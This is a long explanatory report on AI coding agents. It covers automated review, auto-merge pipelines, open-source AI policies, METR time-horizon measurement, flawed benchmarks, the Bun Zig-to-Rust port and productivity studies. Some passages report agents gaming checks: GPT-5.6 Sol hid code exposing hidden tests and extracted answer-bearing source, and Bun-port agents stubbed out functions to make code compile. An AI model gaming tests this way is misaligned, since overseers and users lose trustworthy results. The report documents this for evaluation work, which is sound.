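Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that noisy comments led people to abandon pull requests. They searched the comments on the 98 closed pull requests for words connected with serious problems, such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. In 60% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments contained such words. But they didn't run the same search on the 127 merged pull requests, so it isn't clear that the failed ones had more noise. A low share of serious comments can even be a good sign, because reviewers find few serious problems in a sound change.

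An earlier study they cite gives more persuasive evidence about the quality of the comments. Developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool. This suggests that developers found most of the automated comments wrong, trivial or not worth the effort.

Projects can use automated reviews without letting them approve changes. The database project Apache Doris has contributors run an AI review on their own computers, and a successful review produces a comment on the pull request. According to the project's instructions, the comment is a receipt for a review of a specific commit and doesn't replace a human reviewer's approval.

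### Kiro Crew and merging without a person

Amazon Web Services (AWS) goes further in Kiro Crew, an open-source program for running several coding agents together. It began inside Amazon as a side project by three developers who wanted to start a task, walk away and come back to something worth reviewing, according to Kiro, the AWS team behind it. The Swiss news site inside-it.ch describes how the team handles changes to Kiro Crew itself:

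1. Anyone can report a fault on GitHub, and an agent adds labels to the report. This agent has no tools, so if an attacker hides instructions in the report, the agent can't carry them out.
2. A separate process decides whether a coding agent should write the fix.
3. The change goes through automated tests and several AI reviewers. The reviewers run on different models, so that they don't all overlook the same things.
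4. The checks end in a single verdict, green or red. After a red verdict, the coding agent revises the change and the checks start again.
5. The pipeline merges simple changes itself, and a person decides on all the others.

People still choose what to build, and the whole team discusses large changes. After code is merged, a bot keeps checking that it follows the project's rules.

Three full-time developers merged 1,000 pull requests in one week this way. For a 40-hour week, that is about one every seven minutes per developer. They tried to read every change but gave up within a day. They now spend about a fifth of their time on the automated checks.

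The AI reviewers have sometimes led the coding agent to make code needlessly complex. One reviewer warns about a rare case, the coding agent adds code to handle it, and the next reviewer finds a rare case in that code. After five rounds, ten lines have become a small system that nobody needs. Each warning may be correct, so the team also asks whether each suggested fix is in proportion to the problem.

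AWS's launch announcement supports part of this account. It describes an isolated environment, blocked commands, a signed log of every action and an option for users to require approval for tool requests. It doesn't mention merging without a person. Neither account gives the share of changes that merge automatically, explains which changes count as simple, or reports how many merged changes later turned out to be faulty. The 1,000 pull requests therefore show that a small team can work at this pace, but not whether the resulting software is good. Kiro Crew is also a favourable case, because its developers build agents for a living and designed the checks themselves.

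Chung and Hassan's counts showed that automatic merging was still very rare in mid-2025. The main argument for automatically merging simple changes is that a tired person who approves a thousand changes a week isn't checking them. With automatic merging, the team at least knows which checks have run and can improve them when a faulty change gets through.

### What open-source projects allow

Most open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't build such a pipeline. They have instead written rules about what contributors may submit. The rules differ a good deal on whether contributors may use AI and whether they should disclose it.

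| Project | Code written with AI | Naming the AI | What the contributor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | Expected, in an "Assisted-by" line | Review the code and personally sign off on it |
| LLVM, a set of compiler tools | Allowed | Encouraged for substantial use | Read everything before asking others to review it |
| Kubernetes, which manages software on many servers | Allowed | Forbidden on commits | Take full responsibility for every change |
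| curl, a program for transferring data | Allowed | Required when AI found a reported problem | Check the work and meet the usual standards |
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | Forbidden since April 2024 | – | – |

In the Linux kernel, a sign-off is a line at the end of a commit in which the contributor certifies their right to submit the code under the project's licence. Under the kernel's guide to coding assistants, an AI agent must not add this line, because only a person can make this legal certification.

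The Linux kernel and Kubernetes both hold a human responsible for changes made with AI, but the kernel asks contributors to credit the AI and Kubernetes forbids it. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) prohibits listing an AI as a co-author or adding lines such as "assisted-by", so that each commit names only people who can answer for it by explaining and repairing failures. Kubernetes enforces the rule partly through an existing legal check that every author has signed an agreement about the licensing of contributions. An AI agent can't sign one, so a commit that lists an agent as co-author fails the check, and reviewers can see that it isn't ready.

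A kernel maintainer could reply that a credit line doesn't transfer responsibility, since the human sign-off appears beside it. The line also lets maintainers search for a model's other contributions if that model turns out to make a certain mistake. Kubernetes maintainers can't search this way because their project doesn't allow such lines, and researchers who look for co-author lines will count agents' work there as human. But the rule also prevents contributors from using an AI's name on the commit as an excuse.

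The *Contributing Policy* of KernelCI, a project that tests the Linux kernel, takes a middle position on AI-assisted contributions. Contributors normally don't have to disclose basic editor completions, formatting or purely mechanical changes. For AI-assisted work beyond that, maintainers may ask about the tool or the prompts, request more tests or reject the submission. Contributors must be able to explain and defend every part of what they submit.

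The most common reason for these rules is to protect maintainers' time. Writing a patch used to take longer than reading one, which discouraged people from sending in careless work. With an agent, someone can produce a plausible patch in minutes and leave a volunteer to spend an hour finding out what is wrong with it. LLVM's policy tells contributors not to submit work that isn't worth the time it takes to review. LLVM also bars AI from issues set aside for beginners, because those issues are meant to train new contributors, which doesn't happen when an agent fixes them.

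Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, had a similar problem with security reports. In January 2026, the project stopped paying for them after a stream of convincing but false reports that people had generated with AI. But Stenberg had also thanked researchers who found dozens of real faults by using AI tools carefully. His experience supports judging the report rather than the tool, though this takes work, because someone has to read the false reports before rejecting them.

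Gentoo's ban rests on quality, ethics and copyright. People who dispute the quality argument usually reply that maintainers can already reject bad code, though maintainers need time to read it first. Copyright is harder to deal with through review because a model may reproduce somebody's licensed code, and neither the contributor nor the reviewer can recognise it by reading. The kernel's policy makes the contributor responsible for complying with the licence but doesn't give her a reliable way to check.

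Opponents of bans also argue that nobody can enforce them, because AI-written code looks like any other code once its author has tidied it up. They say a ban therefore keeps out only honest contributors. Supporters can answer that a ban is useful even if it doesn't catch everyone. It lets a maintainer close an obviously generated pull request without an argument, and it puts anyone who lied about where their code came from clearly in the wrong.

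### Why a record of authorship doesn't settle who answers

A perfect log of who wrote each line would resolve some of these disputes, but not the one about responsibility. Suppose an agent wrote all forty lines of the new date parser. The programmer read them, knows why each file must declare its date order, and could repair the parser if it failed. She can answer for the change even though she wrote none of it. Now suppose she typed every line herself, so the log lists her as the sole author, but she followed an AI's suggestion that the customer's country determines the date order. She never thought about suppliers abroad, and when their invoices come out wrong, she can't explain why anyone chose that rule.

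Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls the rule in the second version an "unowned judgment" because AI shaped a consequential decision that no person or institution is ready to stand behind. A log that included the conversation would show where the idea came from, but not whether the programmer had understood and adopted it, or who has to put it right. Ye's distinction is useful because answering for a change involves explaining it, deciding on a correction and dealing with the damage. Having written the code helps someone explain the change, but doesn't determine who must correct it or deal with the damage.

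Naming a responsible person is not enough to solve the problem. Ye refers to research on "moral crumple zones", where the blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. A programmer who must approve a hundred agents' changes a day could be in that position, because her name is on every merge but she can't have understood them all.

Disclosure rules can also discourage honesty. In a study of Chinese newsrooms that Ye describes, journalists hid their use of AI from colleagues because it might look like laziness. Open-source contributors have a similar incentive if disclosure leads to extra scrutiny, as it can at KernelCI, even though that scrutiny may be justified. They have less reason to hide their use of AI if a project questions every contributor about the reasoning behind a change.

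Ye recommends choosing certain decisions for which a person must be able to give reasons, accept challenges and take charge of corrections. His examples come from peer review and journalism, where the product is mostly judgement. Software teams can test a result and often reverse it, so they can leave more decisions unexamined. For the date parser, nobody needs to defend variable names, but someone should be able to defend the rule for ambiguous dates and the treatment of invoices already in the database.

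The Kiro Crew team has moved responsibility to the review record. When someone asks about a change, the team produces a record of what each AI reviewer found, how the agent resolved it and which tests passed, and a person answers for that record, inside-it.ch reports. This is still a form of responsibility, like that of a factory manager who answers for the inspection process without having examined each item. It suits changes where a mistake is easy to fix. But if every reviewer accepted the assumption that the country determines the date order, the record will list the passed checks but give no reason for the assumption. The team can then answer for its decision to let the pipeline merge that sort of change, but it has to work out the reason for the assumption afterwards.

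A company can at least order someone to repair code after it is merged. An open-source contributor who accepted full responsibility for a change can stop replying the day after the merge, leaving the maintainers to repair it. Maintainers therefore have good reason to ask for an explanation of the change while the pull request is still open.

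## How long a task agents can finish alone

An agent that can fix a date parser, which would take a programmer an hour, may still fail at a task that would take her a week. Merge rates don't show this limit, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and often help it before anyone else sees the result. To find the limit, researchers need to test agents without help on tasks of known length. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon.

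### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. **Time people.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
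2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task about six to eight times in a harness, without human help, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

As METR (2026) sets it out, the curve has two adjustable numbers, h and β. For a task of length t, it can be written as

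p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by 2^β. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results, and gives each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones.

The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from about a second to more than 20 hours. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on tests.

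A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work alone (METR, 2026). An agent with a five-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every five-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the project. A maintainer who knows the project well might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would save her less time than someone new to the project.

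### A worked curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values are enough to recover the whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

(289/27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 0.585.

Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds by 2^0.585, or 1.5. For a task of eight hours (480 minutes), the formula gives

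p = 1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.585) = 1 / 2.35 = 43%.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The estimates at the bottom of the table are based on little data, because the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours.

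The estimate in the top row is even less trustworthy. Taken literally, it means that anyone who needs 99% reliability can give the model only jobs that take a person at most seven seconds. That number comes mostly from the shape of the curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail easy ones. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 99% point to seconds and raises the 50% point.

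METR showed the effect with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by recalculating its horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR cites research showing that even people fail roughly one trivial task in 100 or 200.

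The gap between 27 and 289 minutes matters more in practice, because someone who leaves an agent unattended on important work would want it to succeed at least 80% of the time.

### From minutes to more than 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, for example, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 320 minutes, up from 289, and GPT-5's is 214 minutes, up from 138.

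| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

Every value in the table except the one for Claude Opus 4.6 predates a March 2026 correction to METR's software. The software had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, so the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 may be closer to four and a half hours.

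Other reasonable choices change the results more than that mistake did. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

The human completion times are uncertain too. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimates the rest, and it found that only 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also points out that METR needs hard tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its ability, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

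In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

How fast the horizon is growing depends on where the trend line begins and which tasks METR uses.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
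| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models before 2023, the expanded suite's trend uses the original values. The faster rates for recent years suggest that progress has sped up. But part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks, since the expanded suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. Five doublings would take Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 5.3 hours to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. Counting from that model's release, horizons would reach this level in February 2027 if they double every 89 days, in September 2027 at 131 days, and in mid-2028 at 196 days. A task suite whose longest task is under 30 hours couldn't confirm any of these forecasts.

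METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

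A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it could in all the original time-horizon tasks. A trend based on them probably overstates how quickly agents are improving at choosing what to build, or at noticing that an issue describes the wrong problem.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

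| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure, because a stolen answer isn't evidence that the model could have worked it out. The 11.3 hours could be too low, since the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts. This probably inflates the result, because cheating helps more on tasks the model finds hard. Excluding those attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

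The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants finished work, because a fix that passes the tests without solving the problem is a failure for that person. But the amount of cheating also depends on the instructions, as METR notes, so a user who words the task differently might see a different rate. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

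### How two benchmarks lost their value

Time horizons are expensive to measure, so developers more often quote the share of tasks an agent solves on a benchmark. Until 2026 they usually used SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, reports on its September 2026 page about SWE-bench Verified that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

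These faults make high scores hard to interpret. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, about a sixth of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5, with its reported score of 96%, failed only 20 tasks, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82. It could have done so without remembering the original fixes, because a test that rejects some correct solutions will accept others. But a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to match details the issue never mentioned, so at this level a higher score may reflect better memory as much as better programming.

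OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the harder SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of that benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which investigating agents and experienced engineers then examined, with five engineers on each task. The agents' review, which a researcher checked, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

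The faults distort scores in both directions because some tests reject good solutions and others accept bad ones. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests too weak to catch a bad solution, while the agents' review put the share at 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so some broken tasks may remain uncounted.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, which is a reason to confirm its findings independently, but the faults it reports are specific enough for others to check. The faults have less effect on experiments that compare two versions of the same agent, such as one with and one without a training method, because both versions face the same broken tasks. They matter most when someone takes a score of 80% to mean that the agent can solve 80% of real issues.

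### Would maintainers merge the passing patches?

Even a perfect set of tests would leave out much of what a maintainer looks for. To measure the difference, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

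The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their standards over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, problems a programmer could clean up. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem.

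When METR also gave the models credit for patches that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, the gap was about the same size. So the maintainers weren't rejecting patches only because of small remaining flaws.

The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, which is stricter than normal practice. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, contributors had revised almost half of the merged Claude Code pull requests. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which was lenient. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks.

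The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. Over the period studied, the models' scores with maintainers improved about 10 points a year more slowly than their test scores. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when released.

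### Porting Bun in 11 days

Benchmarks contain few tasks longer than a day or two, so evidence about larger jobs has to come from individual projects. The best documented is the port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun's developers kept finding crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing so. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

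Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Jarred Sumner created Bun, and he has worked for Anthropic since it bought the project in December 2025. His article is therefore an account of an Anthropic model by an Anthropic employee, though the code is public. The work went roughly as follows:

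1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of data in memory, which Rust requires programmers to specify.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
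3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. Agents repaired whatever made the tests fail, until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

About 50 of these automated workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. Sumner watched most of the work and usually changed the instructions instead of the code. Two minutes into the main translation, agents began undoing one another's work with Git commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced some functions with empty ones. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

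The longest unattended stretches were much shorter than 11 days. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely mentions one night when the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 while the team slept.

Existing tests made the project possible. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so it could check the Rust version without changes. Bun reports 60,624 tests on Linux, containing almost 1.4 million separate checks, and Sumner says that nobody deleted or skipped any tests. The old code also defined exactly what the new code should do. Most projects have neither advantage, and a team building something new has no old code to follow. Gergely adds that such a port needs an engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing whether it will work. The Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

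The port passed 1.4 million checks, but by July the team had found and fixed 19 faults that it had introduced. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig runs the code inside an `assert` in every version of a program, but Rust drops the code inside a `debug_assert!` from the released version, so an important step ran in the developers' test version but not in the one users got. In another case, an agent had put in a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

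The port also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one test, Bun's memory use after 2,000 builds fell from 6.7 GB to 0.6 GB. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found a matching version number in the copy on his computer. Prisma, a database company, had met two faults in its own service, a memory leak and a pool of database connections that locked up. Neither occurred when it tested the Rust version.

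Bun 1.4, the first regular release in Rust, came out on 20 August (Bun, 2026). A follow-up on 4 September fixed 202 issues (Bun, 2026), but that number is poor evidence about the port because a release usually fixes both old and new bugs. A better test will be how easily the team can change the new code over the next few years.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That doesn't mean Claude Fable 5 has a time horizon of three working years, because METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. Much of the port consisted of separate files and compiler errors, and a person made the decisions that kept the pieces consistent. The project therefore shows how much work agents can do when an expert has divided it up and a program can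 check the results.

### What the laboratories report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents in their own AI research, where far fewer results have a ready-made test. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself.

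According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. So even if the agents eventually succeeded at every task of that length, they finished fewer than half of them alone. That would put their 50% horizon for this work, as METR defines it, below eight hours and perhaps below four, although METR's suite had put several models above ten hours. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may measure length differently and people sometimes step in when they don't need to. But it fits the idea that horizons are shorter on real work than on self-contained tasks.

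Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes the main role under human supervision. According to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model could misjudge who led a piece of work, especially when people made the important decisions in a meeting that left no record. The rise is probably too large to be only a rating error, but the index doesn't measure the quality of the work, and the share can also grow because staff hand over more small, routine jobs.

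Anthropic and OpenAI have data that outsiders lack, so their figures are useful. But they also sell the models, and nobody outside the companies can rerun the measurements.

### Outside tests of research work

Outside evaluators can reach conclusions that a company wouldn't choose, but they often depend on the company for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026). Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. Although an outsider produced that result, readers can't fully check it because the study is heavily redacted.

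METR has also run a test that needed no company data. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. METR based the test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated from interviews with contributors and a model's estimates that each further 1% gain in speed requires about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

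Six models then tried to improve an already highly tuned version, each spending up to $10,000. The apparent gains of the two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of a researcher's time at METR's assumed rate. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, so the crossover could be well off. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

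*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on work that, unlike that contest, has no number to improve. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

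Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. It would help if other experts judged the agents' papers and the human ones without knowing which was which. Still, METR's staff came to a similar view of the AI-designed evaluations in a separate test. In both cases, the agents produced complete work that experts in the subject found wasn't worth using.

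## What delegation to agents does to software output

An agent can finish a task on its own without helping its team deliver more software. If it fixes an invoicing bug in ten minutes but the pull request waits a week for review, customers get wrong invoices for another week. Lines of code, commits and pull requests measure how much code a team produces. Releases measure the software it delivers, and downloads give some idea of whether anyone uses it. Most evidence on agents and productivity is about code production, so it supports weaker conclusions about delivery than the headline numbers suggest.

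### METR's first trial

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers in early randomised trials, including one of GitHub Copilot in 2023, finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI.

METR's trial in early 2025 was closer to ordinary work. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

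Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Because METR randomly chose which tasks would be done with AI, this is good evidence that AI slowed down the developers in the study, but much weaker evidence about other developers. Those in the study knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and they used tools from February to June 2025, when most coding agents were new or not yet released.

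The participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that ten of them also added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code on tasks where they could use AI. A manager who counted their lines of code, or asked them whether AI was helping, would have concluded that it was.

### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

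| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR printed the second result as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The minus sign means that tasks took less time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms this and says that newer models seem to "cause material acceleration". Some posts presented the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objects, since METR itself considers the data unreliable and both intervals include zero.

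The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the group without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

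METR thinks these problems most likely made AI look less helpful than it was, because the missing people and tasks were those AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, partly supports this. It found that AI sped up the whole sample by 6%, and tasks for which developers had predicted large savings by 12%. Even 12% is modest, though the tasks people held back may have been more extreme than any they submitted.

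METR has proposed several new designs for the trial. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from choosing their own, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even more likely to refuse to take part. No results from a redesigned trial seem to be public yet.

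METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and Kwa puts the average self-reported gain in METR's survey work at around two times. That figure should be discounted because participants in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.5, depending on what they meant by "20% faster". If people in 2026 overestimated by as much, a reported gain of two times would be an actual gain of about 1.4 times. They may be better judges now that they have more experience with the tools, but nobody has shown that they are.

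### What "time per task" means with several agents

The second trial also had a measurement problem that better pay wouldn't fix. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a programmer needs 40 minutes to fix a typical bug by hand. At nine o'clock she gives one bug to each of three agents. She spends ten minutes on each bug, describing it and checking the fix, and all three are fixed by ten o'clock.

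| Measure | Time per bug | Compared with 40 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| From start to finish | 60 minutes | 50% longer |
| Hours worked divided by bugs fixed | 20 minutes | Twice as fast |
| Her own attention | 10 minutes | Four times as fast |

All three measures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A customer waiting for one fix cares about the 60 minutes. An employer cares about the 20 minutes if the developer does nothing else during the hour, and about the ten minutes if she can use the other half hour well. Switching between tasks also takes time and attention, so she may not get much done in the gaps.

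A second difficulty is that people give agents tasks they would never have done by hand. Suppose a researcher spends one hour getting an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken her ten hours by hand. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of work to her, she wouldn't have built it without the agent, so her gain is one hour rather than the nine she seems to have saved.

Both effects can inflate estimates of time saved. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that Claude Code had cut the time for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain and suspects that running more agents at once raised some of them.

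### A company that tried to double its pull requests

Studies of real workplaces don't need volunteers who will give up AI, but workers choose when to start using it, and those who start early may differ from the rest.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

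The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after she started using it, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. If her output rises by 50% while theirs rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

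| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Average developer, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after AI, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 |
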